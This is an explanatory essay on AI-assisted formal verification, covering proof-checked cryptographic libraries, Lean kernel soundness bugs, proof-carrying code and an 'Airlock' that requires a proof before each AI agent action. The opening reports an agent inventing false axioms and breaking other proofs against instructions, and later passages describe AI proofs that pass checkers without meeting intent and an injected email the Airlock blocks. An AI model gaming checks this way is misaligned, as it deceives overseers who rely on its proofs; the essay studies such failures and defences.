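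An audit found that 11 of the proofs used axioms that the agent had invented. All but one of these axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs were valid on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The instructions had forbidden both, but no software enforced those instructions. Software enforced only the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held through all 451 rounds.

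In fresh sessions, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties without cheating, for $45. Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. Their finished system, CryptoProver, starts a new session for each part of the library. It disregards the agent's own report of success and runs eight automatic checks, which reject, among other things, new axioms, weakened specifications and proofs copied from the project's history.

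EasyProver has similar protection. It fixes the theorem before the search begins, and a separate program confirms that the final file has no gaps and uses only permitted axioms.

### Cryptographic libraries

Cryptography suits this method well. The programs are fairly small, published standards define exactly what they should compute, and errors can be disastrous. Sun and colleagues mention a faulty change to the Debian version of OpenSSL that made secret keys guessable.

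With its checks in place, CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek again, this time writing the internal specifications as well as the proofs. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99, whereas the library's developers had reported five months of work by three people. The comparison overstates CryptoProver's advantage, because Sun's team gave it the contracts for the library's public functions, a vocabulary of definitions and a collection of trusted arithmetic facts. But CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before, against a specification that people wrote from the public standard.

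*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a larger effort, in which agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. That is roughly a hundredth of seL4's cost per line, although seL4 is an operating-system kernel, which is a different kind of program, and its developers also had to build many of their tools.

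*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents writing and verifying security software in Ada/SPARK. Valid proofs did not prevent every error. One program derived keys with parts in the wrong order and still passed every proof obligation. Another encoded data correctly for only one of the parameter sets it was meant to handle. A prover can't catch such errors unless the obligations rule them out.

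Anthropic and the company Theorem took their specifications from the fuzzing tests that many open-source projects already have. Claude turned these tests into formal statements about *all* inputs within stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

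The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that one of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and proved the new versions correct. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the functions through which data enters a library. They apply only to single-threaded programs running on a particular processor design in a model of Linux.

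### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had used AlphaProof Code, a system of cooperating AI agents, to verify core protections of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The proof covers the compiled machine code for Arm processors, so it would expose any error the compiler introduced into that code.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a program. People and agents then drafted specifications for the cryptography in libsignal, Signal's software library. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the machine instructions carry it out. The summary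 of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower total of "over three million lines".

The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people reviewed every specification and the 1% of the codebase that agents flagged for a second look. The researchers tested the method by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications are substantive, since an empty specification would have allowed both bugs.

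The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they analysed, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. But EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the team verified a small program built around the library for conversations between two people, not all of libsignal. The proof also takes the low-level cryptographic components as given and relies on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. An app could use the verified code and still compromise its users' privacy by copying messages before encrypting them.

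Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as writing, "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove." For the cart, that would mean spending less time on the algebra of the guard and more on whether passive safety is the right requirement.

### What undecidability rules out

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove a limit that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing established in 1936: no procedure can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the idea to programs, showing that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

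To see why, imagine a cart that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture about whole numbers while it drives, and disconnects its brakes if it finds one. The cart is safe only if the search never succeeds. A tool that could decide the safety of every program would therefore also have to settle every conjecture of this kind. AI models are also procedures that run on computers, so the limit applies to them too, however capable they become.

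This rules out a checker that accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. A scheme that requires proofs only needs a checker that never accepts an unsafe program, even if it rejects some safe ones. Designers can also choose programs that are easy to reason about. A cart doesn't need to do number theory, and the three-option controller can be proved safe in less than a page.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 has a similar consequence. In any consistent formal system that has checkable rules and can express ordinary arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. Some safe programs will therefore have no proof of safety in the chosen system, and a strict proof requirement would exclude them.

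These results do not apply to many practical obligations. Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, and the cart's obligations for a single cycle are of this kind. Questions about a program with a fixed amount of memory are also decidable, because it has only finitely many states. In both cases the obstacle is the amount of computation required. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years.

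A good proof avoids going through the cases one by one, but a person or program has to find it in the time available. EasyProver left 943 of the sampled statements about Rust programs unresolved. It had only 30 minutes for each, so lack of time is a more likely explanation than undecidability.

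## Checking the proof and knowing what must be trusted

Suppose a contractor writes the cart's controller and sends the warehouse a Lean file meant to prove it safe. The warehouse's staff can run a checker to find out whether the proof is valid, even if they don't know whether the contractor is competent or honest, or whether an AI model wrote the proof. But the result also depends on several things nobody has proved, including the checker's own correctness, and someone at the warehouse has to know what they are.

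### What the kernel does with a proof

In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the kernel works out what that expression proves. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Write Inv(s) for "the invariant holds in state s", and suppose the contractor's file contains two proofs:

- *start* proves Inv(s₀), where s₀ is the cart's starting state.
- *brake* proves that for every state s, if Inv(s) then Inv(s′), where s′ is the state after one cycle of braking from s.

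The expression brake(s₀, start) should then prove that the invariant still holds after one cycle of braking from s₀. The kernel determines that brake, applied to s₀, needs a proof of Inv(s₀). It checks that start is such a proof and accepts the expression. If the contractor had replaced start with a proof of d > 0, the kernel would have rejected the expression, because d > 0 and Inv(s₀) are different claims.

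People rarely write these expressions by hand. They write tactics and shorthand, which a much larger program, the *elaborator*, translates into the kernel's language. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who can check that the accounts balance without knowing the business. As with LCF, mistakes outside a sound kernel can't produce a false theorem, so the warehouse doesn't have to trust the contractor.

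A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious program could tamper with a checker running in the same process. A careful reviewer therefore exports the finished proof as plain data and has a kernel recheck it from scratch. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in algebra, calls this replaying.

### The de Bruijn criterion

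The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work in 1967 on Automath, a language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it produces proofs that a small independent program can check. A sceptic can then read that program or write another one. LCF did not meet this criterion. It discarded each proof step after checking it, so outsiders had no finished proof to check and had to trust LCF's own kernel.

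Kernels vary a lot in size. The Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention has 300 lines, and the kernel of HOL Light, another descendant of LCF, has about 400. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines of C++, and Rocq's has well over ten thousand. The larger kernels have more built in, such as rules for defining new types of data and ways to check an equation by calculation. This makes proofs shorter, but a sceptic has more code to read. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, questioned Lean's choice of a larger kernel in the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

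Several people have written separate kernels for Lean, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page shows that an experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs in a public test collection and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

The warehouse has to trust six layers.

| Layer | What it is for the cart | An error the kernel won't report |
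|---|---|---|
| Statement | "In every run of the model, if v ≠ 0, then d > 0" | The theorem covers only people who stand still |
| Definitions | What "run", v and d mean | d is the distance to the nearest shelf |
| Axioms | Claims that the proof uses without proving them | An extra axiom lets every cart stop instantly |
| Kernel | The program that checks each step | It accepts an invalid step |
| Compiler | The program that turns the kernel and the controller into machine code | It mistranslates one of them |
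| Hardware | The chips that run the kernel and the controller | A circuit gives a wrong result |

The contractor can state an assumption about the brakes in the theorem itself, which could begin "if the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s²", or make it an axiom. Stating it in the theorem is better because anyone who reads the theorem will see it, whereas readers will see an axiom only if they have Lean list the axioms.

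Most Lean proofs use three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection, and the third makes objects equal when a definition groups them together. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can use these axioms and Lean's other rules to prove that the whole system is free of contradiction, unless it contains one.

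*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a logic only needs to be consistent for its proofs of a program's safety properties to be trusted. Suppose Lean's logic proves that a program never reaches a bad state, but the program does reach one after a million steps. The logic can also prove that the program reaches the bad state, by following it for those million steps. A consistent logic cannot prove both a statement and its opposite. For a liveness property, the logic must also be sound, because a consistent logic can prove that a search will eventually end when it never does.

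The compiler layer includes the *runtime*, the code that manages memory and text for every compiled Lean program. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a test of a compression library that had a Lean proof of correctness. Claude ran 16 fuzzers against the library for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions. The fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory vulnerability, a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the library's proof did not cover.

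Faults in this layer can affect the checking too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 apparently approving a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem. The trick relied on a bug in a low-level function that cuts up strings of text, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Lean also has a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code and taking the answer as true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a reader must then also trust the entire compiler, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

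### The reviewer's audit

*AI4SLT* (2026) reports that AI models in a statistics project submitted proofs that passed the checker but did not establish what people meant. A reviewer must therefore do more than run the checker. On 12 November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have verified in Lean. Eight days later, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and reviewers asked much the same questions about it.

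They first had to establish that the theorem was the agreed one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib before Alpöge had a proof, so he could not have adjusted the statement to fit his proof. A tool called comparator confirmed that his theorem matched it. The warehouse has no such public statement for its cart, so it should write its own, preferably before the contractor delivers anything, in a file that imports only definitions it trusts.

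Then they had to check that no step was missing. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a proof and work on the rest first. It records any theorem that depends on such a gap as relying on an axiom called sorryAx. The reviewer can therefore check for both gaps and invented axioms by having Lean list every axiom behind the theorem. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did this for Alpöge's five main theorems. He found the three standard axioms and no sorryAx, according to Báo Mới's *AI hỗ trợ giải bài toán 167 năm* (2026).

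Finally, the proof had to pass other checkers. Reviewers exported it as inert data, and several independent kernels accepted it. One of them, nanoda, validated 1,484,729 declarations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine at MIT produced an identical proof file of 61.5 billion bytes.

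The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the resulting certificate. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the organization as having "full confidence" in the proof and reports that it also certified the statement.

### When the kernel is wrong

No kernel has a record that supports the claim on Lean's website that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true and from which anything follows. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in the system now called Rocq. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted certain circular definitions that led to a contradiction.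 Isabelle's developers then added a stricter check.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, so checking an exported proof with comparator was still safe.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it's even, triple it and add one when it's odd, and keep going, you will eventually reach 1. Lean and nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to an account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for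 Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had skipped part of a check on nested definitions. nanoda didn't have that bug, but according to Lean's notes on the fix, Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda. Using comparator would not have caught the error.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* reports that Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more soundness issues that OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the kernel. Lean's release notes also describe a bug where nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, even though nanoda is a separate implementation.

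These cases weaken the argument for using several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is probably true of most bugs, but people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

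Paulson has long thought that users worry too much about soundness bugs. In a discussion that Matthias Schmalz started on the Isabelle mailing list, he wrote, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes a 2016 message in which Paulson added that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false.

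Paulson was writing about people who wanted to know whether their theorems were true and would have found a kernel bug only by accident. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may try millions of variations, and a soundness bug lets it succeed on every task. So the old record is much weaker evidence about proofs from such systems, and the warehouse should use the latest version of every checker.

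A stronger defence is to prove the checker correct. According to Mint, two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's theorem, any proof that a checker never accepts a proof of False must assume something that the logic it checks cannot prove. Such a proof still replaces trust in thousands of lines of code with trust in a much shorter list of assumptions.

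Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. That seems very unlikely. Kumar's disproof got past two checkers, but a false proof of the hypothesis would have had to get past more, including two with correctness proofs, after Lean's developers had spent months fixing bugs.

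### How much people still have to read

A reader working full time at 200 lines an hour would need more than 40 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. The statement of the hypothesis takes one line, according to Xataka. That line relies on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers, but many other theorems use the same definitions, and a mistake in them would probably have made some of those theorems impossible to prove.

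The Signal verification has a shorter proof but requires people to trust far more. Its 6.5 million lines of proof rest on roughly 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, according to Libnanews. At the same speed, one person could read those 26,000 lines in 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks, which is feasible and much quicker than reading the proof. But they describe a processor, an operating system and what an attacker can do, and nobody has spent decades using these definitions, so an error in them is more likely than an error in the definition of the zeta function.

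The cart is an intermediate case. Its specification and equations of motion fit on a page, so several people can read them in full and argue about every line.

### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem gradually, as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and that a written proof alone does not make them certain. In one of their examples, American and Japanese topologists had proofs of contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group's proof then supported the Americans.

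De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not expect anything like this to happen with proofs about programs, which are long and boring. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They saw no reason for that proof to increase anyone's confidence, because nobody would read it or tell a friend about it. They also thought that a real system's specification would be long and keep changing, making it as hard to trust as the program.

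The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that no vote can decide which. Edsger Dijkstra called the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Both defended proof in general, but neither explained why anyone should believe a particular 20,000-line proof. A contributor to a 2019 mailing-list discussion titled *Fetzer* argued, more usefully, that people now use tools to produce proofs about programs, so what matters is how often the tools are wrong. He expected more errors from new tools that few people have used, as with compilers.

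The Kepler conjecture also supports the case for machine checking. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% certain of it. Hales then organised a machine-checked proof, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo showed other mathematicians a 900-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it after the checkers had accepted Alpöge's 17 million lines.

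So De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read such proofs, but wrong to conclude that the proofs could not justify confidence. Their argument is much stronger for specifications and definitions, because no proof checker can check whether those are right. Mathlib's definitions have earned trust in the way the three described, through years of use by many people, but a definition that one contractor wrote last week has not yet been tested that way.

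Besides certainty, a proof can give readers understanding, which the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* names as a second thing people value in proofs. The mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that no human yet understood the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to TecnoAndroid, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved after the certification. The warehouse can run its cart safely without understanding the proof, but understanding it would help its engineers if they wanted to change the controller.

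### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as a mathematical object from a program as something that makes a machine behave in a certain way. A proof can establish what happens on an *abstract* machine, because its designers define what each instruction does. But a physical chip's behavior depends on causes in the world, which people can learn about only by observation, so a proof cannot establish what the chip will do.

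Ten researchers complained in a letter to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, since nobody in it claimed to prove things about physical chips. The logician Jon Barwise saw the same situation in all applied mathematics, where theorems are about a model of a thing and people can easily mistake the model for the thing. Fetzer's conclusion is correct, but verification is still useful. Engineers can prove more of the system correct, starting with the source code, then the compiler, then the design of the chip, though they will always have to test the physical chip.

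Experiments suggest that proofs make software better on real machines. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a test of C compilers that used randomly generated programs to look for wrong results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. The few errors they found early on in CompCert were all outside the part that its proof covered. They found no wrong results in the version then under development, despite testing it for about six years of processor time.

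Fetzer's distinction also had commercial consequences. The British Ministry of Defence had developed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses where a failure could kill people, and its promoters advertised the design as mathematically proven. Avra Cohn, who had done much of the proof at Cambridge, warned in 1989 that proofs could not cover the physical chip or its designers' intentions. Her own proof did not extend down to the circuits. Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 for misrepresenting what had been proved. The company went into liquidation before trial, so the court never ruled on what a seller promises by calling a chip proven.

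## Demanding a proof before each program or action runs

A valid proof does not by itself stop an unproven program from running. Suppose the contractor proves one version of the cart's controller safe, and a technician later installs a faster version. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to the old version. The warehouse needs a gatekeeper, a program that works out what must be proved about a controller before starting it, checks the proof, and refuses to start the controller if the check fails.

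Necula and Lee built a gatekeeper of this kind for operating systems (*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, 1996). Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the idea to hardware that would run powerful AI only with a proof that it meets a formal specification.

### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, controls memory and devices. Some programs run much faster inside it, but a bug there can crash the whole computer. Operating systems therefore usually keep outsiders' code out of the kernel or check what it does at every step. Necula and Lee wanted the kernel to run outsiders' machine code at full speed, with no checks while it runs.

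In their method, *proof-carrying code*, the designers of the receiving system first publish a *safety policy*. It has three parts:

- a procedure that computes an obligation from any piece of machine code
- the logical rules that a proof may use
- a precondition, which states what the receiving system guarantees whenever it calls the code

The sender writes a program, uses the procedure to compute the obligation, proves it, and attaches the proof. The receiver computes the obligation again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof establishes it.

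In one of their examples, the operating system keeps two words of memory for each user, a tag and a data word. The user's code may read both but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. A user wants to install code that adds 1 to the data word when this is allowed. In simplified form, the code is:

1. read the data word
2. read the tag
3. add 1 to the copy of the data word
4. if the tag is 0, go to line 6
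5. write the result to the data word
6. stop

The procedure starts at the end and works backwards, as in Floyd's method from 1967. Line 6 requires nothing. Line 5 requires permission to write to the data word. Line 4 weakens this requirement, because the program reaches line 5 only if the tag is not 0. Line 3 doesn't touch memory, and lines 2 and 1 require permission to read. The obligation is therefore that whenever the precondition holds,

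the code may read both words, and if the tag is not 0, it may write to the data word.

The precondition grants exactly these permissions, so the proof is short. If the user deleted line 4, the code would need permission to write to the data word regardless of the tag's value. The precondition doesn't grant that permission, so no proof would exist.

This also protects against tampering. If somebody alters the code on its way to the receiver, the obligation will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered code also obeys the policy. A digital signature is much weaker evidence because it shows only who sent the code, not whether the code is safe.

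The receiver has to trust the policy and the checker, but not the sender, the sender's compiler or the program that found the proof. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and checked the proof in this example in 1.4 milliseconds.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on *packet filters*, small programs that check each packet of data arriving over a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of working memory, and write only to the working memory. It also allowed only forward jumps, so no filter could run forever. They wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor.

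| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one port, using the TCP protocol | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The theorem prover, which Necula and Lee called "a toy", took five to ten seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than checking it took. When the prover got stuck, a programmer had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic.

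They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University and compared them with three alternatives. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter, interprets a filter one instruction at a time and checks its memory accesses, and it was about ten times slower than the filters with proofs. The filters with proofs also ran about 25% faster than filters that used *software fault isolation*, which adds checks to the machine code itself. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a language whose compiler adds checks where it can't rule out an error.

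Software fault isolation is the fairest comparison because Necula and Lee used the same handwritten code and only added the checks. So most of the tenfold advantage over the standard method probably comes from avoiding interpretation rather than checks.

The receiver checks the proof only once, so the checking time matters less the longer the filter runs. The TCP filter saved enough time to make up for the check after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD Packet Filter, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

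Programs with loops were harder to prove safe. Necula and Lee also proved the safety of a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. Their prover could not find the loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass through the loop, so they wrote it by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds. Proofs can also grow exponentially with program length, although this did not happen in their examples.

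If a proof is too hard to find, the sender can add a check to the program. For instance, a program that tests an address before writing to it is slower but easier to prove safe. The cart's guard also makes the proof easier. Nobody can prove that an arbitrary route planner will keep the cart at a safe distance, but if the software tests the gap before every acceleration, the proof takes less than a page.

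Necula published a more general account of proof-carrying code in 1997, but operating systems mostly did not adopt the technique. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs into its kernel after a built-in analyser checks them, and does not require a proof. This is easier for the sender, but the analyser has to work out why a program is safe. That makes it far more complicated than a proof checker, and users have to trust all of it.

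### A proof for every action

Proof-carrying code works for a program that is complete before it runs. An AI agent that arranges a trip chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete program to prove safe in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore requires a proof for each action.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission, so the two sides sign a contract written in a formal language. The agent must never commit more than 2,000 euros in total, including fees, or send the passport to anyone but the consulate. An AI model must also rate each hotel at least 7 out of 10, and its rating counts as true under the contract.

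The agent runs in isolation and can act only through a program called the *Airlock*. To use a tool, such as the one for booking hotels, the agent sends the Airlock the tool's name, the input and a proof. The Airlock writes the obligation itself, checks the proof against it, and uses the tool only if the proof is valid. Otherwise the agent receives an error message and can try again.

The obligation depends on four things:

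- The *state* s records everything the contract is about, such as the money committed so far and who has received the passport.
- The *constraint* C(s) is true if the state satisfies all the clauses.
- The *tool model* D(i, s, s′) is true if a call with input i that starts in state s could put the system in state s′, either during the call or at the end. It also allows for changes that other people cause in the meantime.
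- The *view* View(s) is the part of the state that the agent can see.

If the agent sees v and wants to make a call with input i, it must prove that for every state s in which the contract is running, View(s) = v and C(s) is true:

1. D(i, s, s′) is true for at least one s′, and
2. C(s′) is true for every s′ for which D(i, s, s′) is true.

The tool model is a small environment model. It must be an overapproximation, meaning that it allows every outcome the real tool can produce, because the proof covers only the outcomes that the model allows. The proof covers those outcomes from every starting state that the agent can't rule out.

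### The travel budget

Suppose the agent has booked the first night and committed 900 euros. It now proposes to book a second hotel that meets the rating requirement, capping the charge at 1,150 euros, including fees. In a simple model of the booking tool, the committed total either stays the same or rises by the full cap. The total could therefore reach 2,050 euros, which exceeds the budget. Condition 2 is false, so a sound checker will not accept any proof of it. This is true even if the hotel would have charged only 1,080 euros, because the contract limits the committed total.

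With a cap of 1,000 euros, the total after the call is either 900 or 1,900. Both are within the 2,000-euro budget, so the agent can prove the obligation with two comparisons, and the Airlock makes the booking. Nobody had to set a limit for each hotel in advance. The agent can divide the budget in any way that keeps the total within it at each step.

The proof doesn't show that the booking is a good idea. The booking leaves only 100 euros for the third night, and the agent may not find a hotel for that price. The budget is a safety property, so an agent can satisfy it without ever completing the trip.

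What the agent can prove also depends on what it can see. If the family hid the running total, the agent would have to consider every total from 0 to 2,000 euros. Any booking would break the budget if the total were already 2,000, so the agent could never prove that a booking was allowed. Designers can hide the passport's contents without causing this problem, because those contents don't affect whether a booking is allowed.

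### Why the model must cover the call

Without Condition 1, the method would be unsafe. Suppose the model of the booking tool describes only bookings in euros, and the agent asks for one in dollars. The model then allows no states, so no s′ can violate the constraint and Condition 2 is automatically true. But the real tool might accept the request and commit an amount that nobody has accounted for. Because Condition 1 is false here, the Airlock refuses the call.

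Designers can use the same condition to restrict a tool on purpose. The Airlock holds the family's 300-euro fee for the agency, separate from the travel budget, until the work is done. The model of the payment tool covers only states in which the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, so the agent has to prove both before it can collect the fee. With a valid proof, the agent needs no further approval from the family, so the family can't refuse to pay for completed work.

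### When things change during the check

An agent may need several seconds to find a proof, and the state can change in that time. The Airlock deals with this by repeatedly running a *control step*, a routine that reads the state and then waits, corrects something or ends the contract. Each request specifies the view its proof relies on and n, the maximum number of control steps that may pass before the call. The agent must prove a *delayed obligation*, which requires that conditions 1 and 2 hold in every state reachable in at most n control steps from any state matching the view.

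Suppose the trip's budget also pays for a search service that can charge up to 2 euros during each control step and 10 euros during a booking. With 900 euros committed and a booking capped at 1,000, the total could reach

900 + 2n + 10 + 1,000 = 1,910 + 2n.

This stays within 2,000 euros as long as n is at most 45. A larger n gives the agent more time to find a proof, but more can then change before the call, so fewer calls are provable. A request expires if more than n control steps pass, and becomes invalid if the agent makes another call in the meantime. Each accepted proof permits only one call.

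### What the theorems guarantee and assume

In their main theorem, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that all the clauses hold throughout the contract, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. They use the same kind of argument that works for the cart, with the constraint as the invariant. The constraint holds when the contract starts, the designers have proved in advance that control steps preserve it, and each call comes with a proof that the call preserves it too.

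The theorem therefore also covers an agent that somebody has tricked. In one of the paper's examples, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the agent tries to. The Airlock refuses because the address is not the consulate's, so no proof exists. It does this without recognising the email as a trick.

To reach conclusions about the real world and about every possible agent, Ciliberto and colleagues need seven assumptions.

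| Assumption | Example from the trip | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | It never accepts a proof that 2,050 is at most 2,000 | The clauses hold in the recorded state |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen | A booking never adds more than its cap to the total | The clauses hold in the recorded state |
| The control step is safe | The contract starts within budget, and waiting doesn't break it | The clauses hold in the recorded state |
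| The Airlock follows its algorithm | It books the hotel that the proof was about | The clauses hold in the recorded state |
| The records match the world | The total includes every payment the agency could trigger | The family is safe in the real world |
| The clauses are adequate | Keeping to them really does protect the family | The family is safe in the real world |
| The agent is isolated | It can affect the bookings only through the Airlock | The result holds for every agent |

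The method's main attraction is that none of these assumptions is about the agent's honesty or intelligence. But some are about other people, so the family can lose money even when every proof is valid, for example if a hotel charges 1,200 euros on a booking capped at 1,000. The Airlock also has to record a payment instruction before sending it, because the payment company may charge the account before its reply arrives. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging tools, models and proofs in reusable modules, so that people writing new payment contracts don't have to solve such problems again.

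They also prove that a standard contract can end in only one of three ways: it never starts, the agent completes the job and collects its fee, or the control step terminates it. The travel contract has a 30-day deadline, by which the Airlock must begin either the payment or the termination. They do not prove that the agent will succeed in booking the trip.

Another result shows that the obligation is no stricter than necessary. If a rule uses only the view and permits only calls that are safe according to the models, then every call it permits also meets the obligation. In practice the Airlock can still refuse safe calls, because a model may allow things that never happen or the agent may fail to find a proof that exists.

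The accompanying Lean code contains formal definitions and checked proofs, matches them to results in the paper, and lists their assumptions. The paper's short section on the Lean code doesn't list the theorems the code covers.

Ciliberto and colleagues have written an implementation but report no trial in which agents use it for real work. They say a trial should measure whether agents find proofs in time, what the system costs, and how many tasks it completes. The number of completed tasks is important because an Airlock that refused every request would have a perfect safety record.

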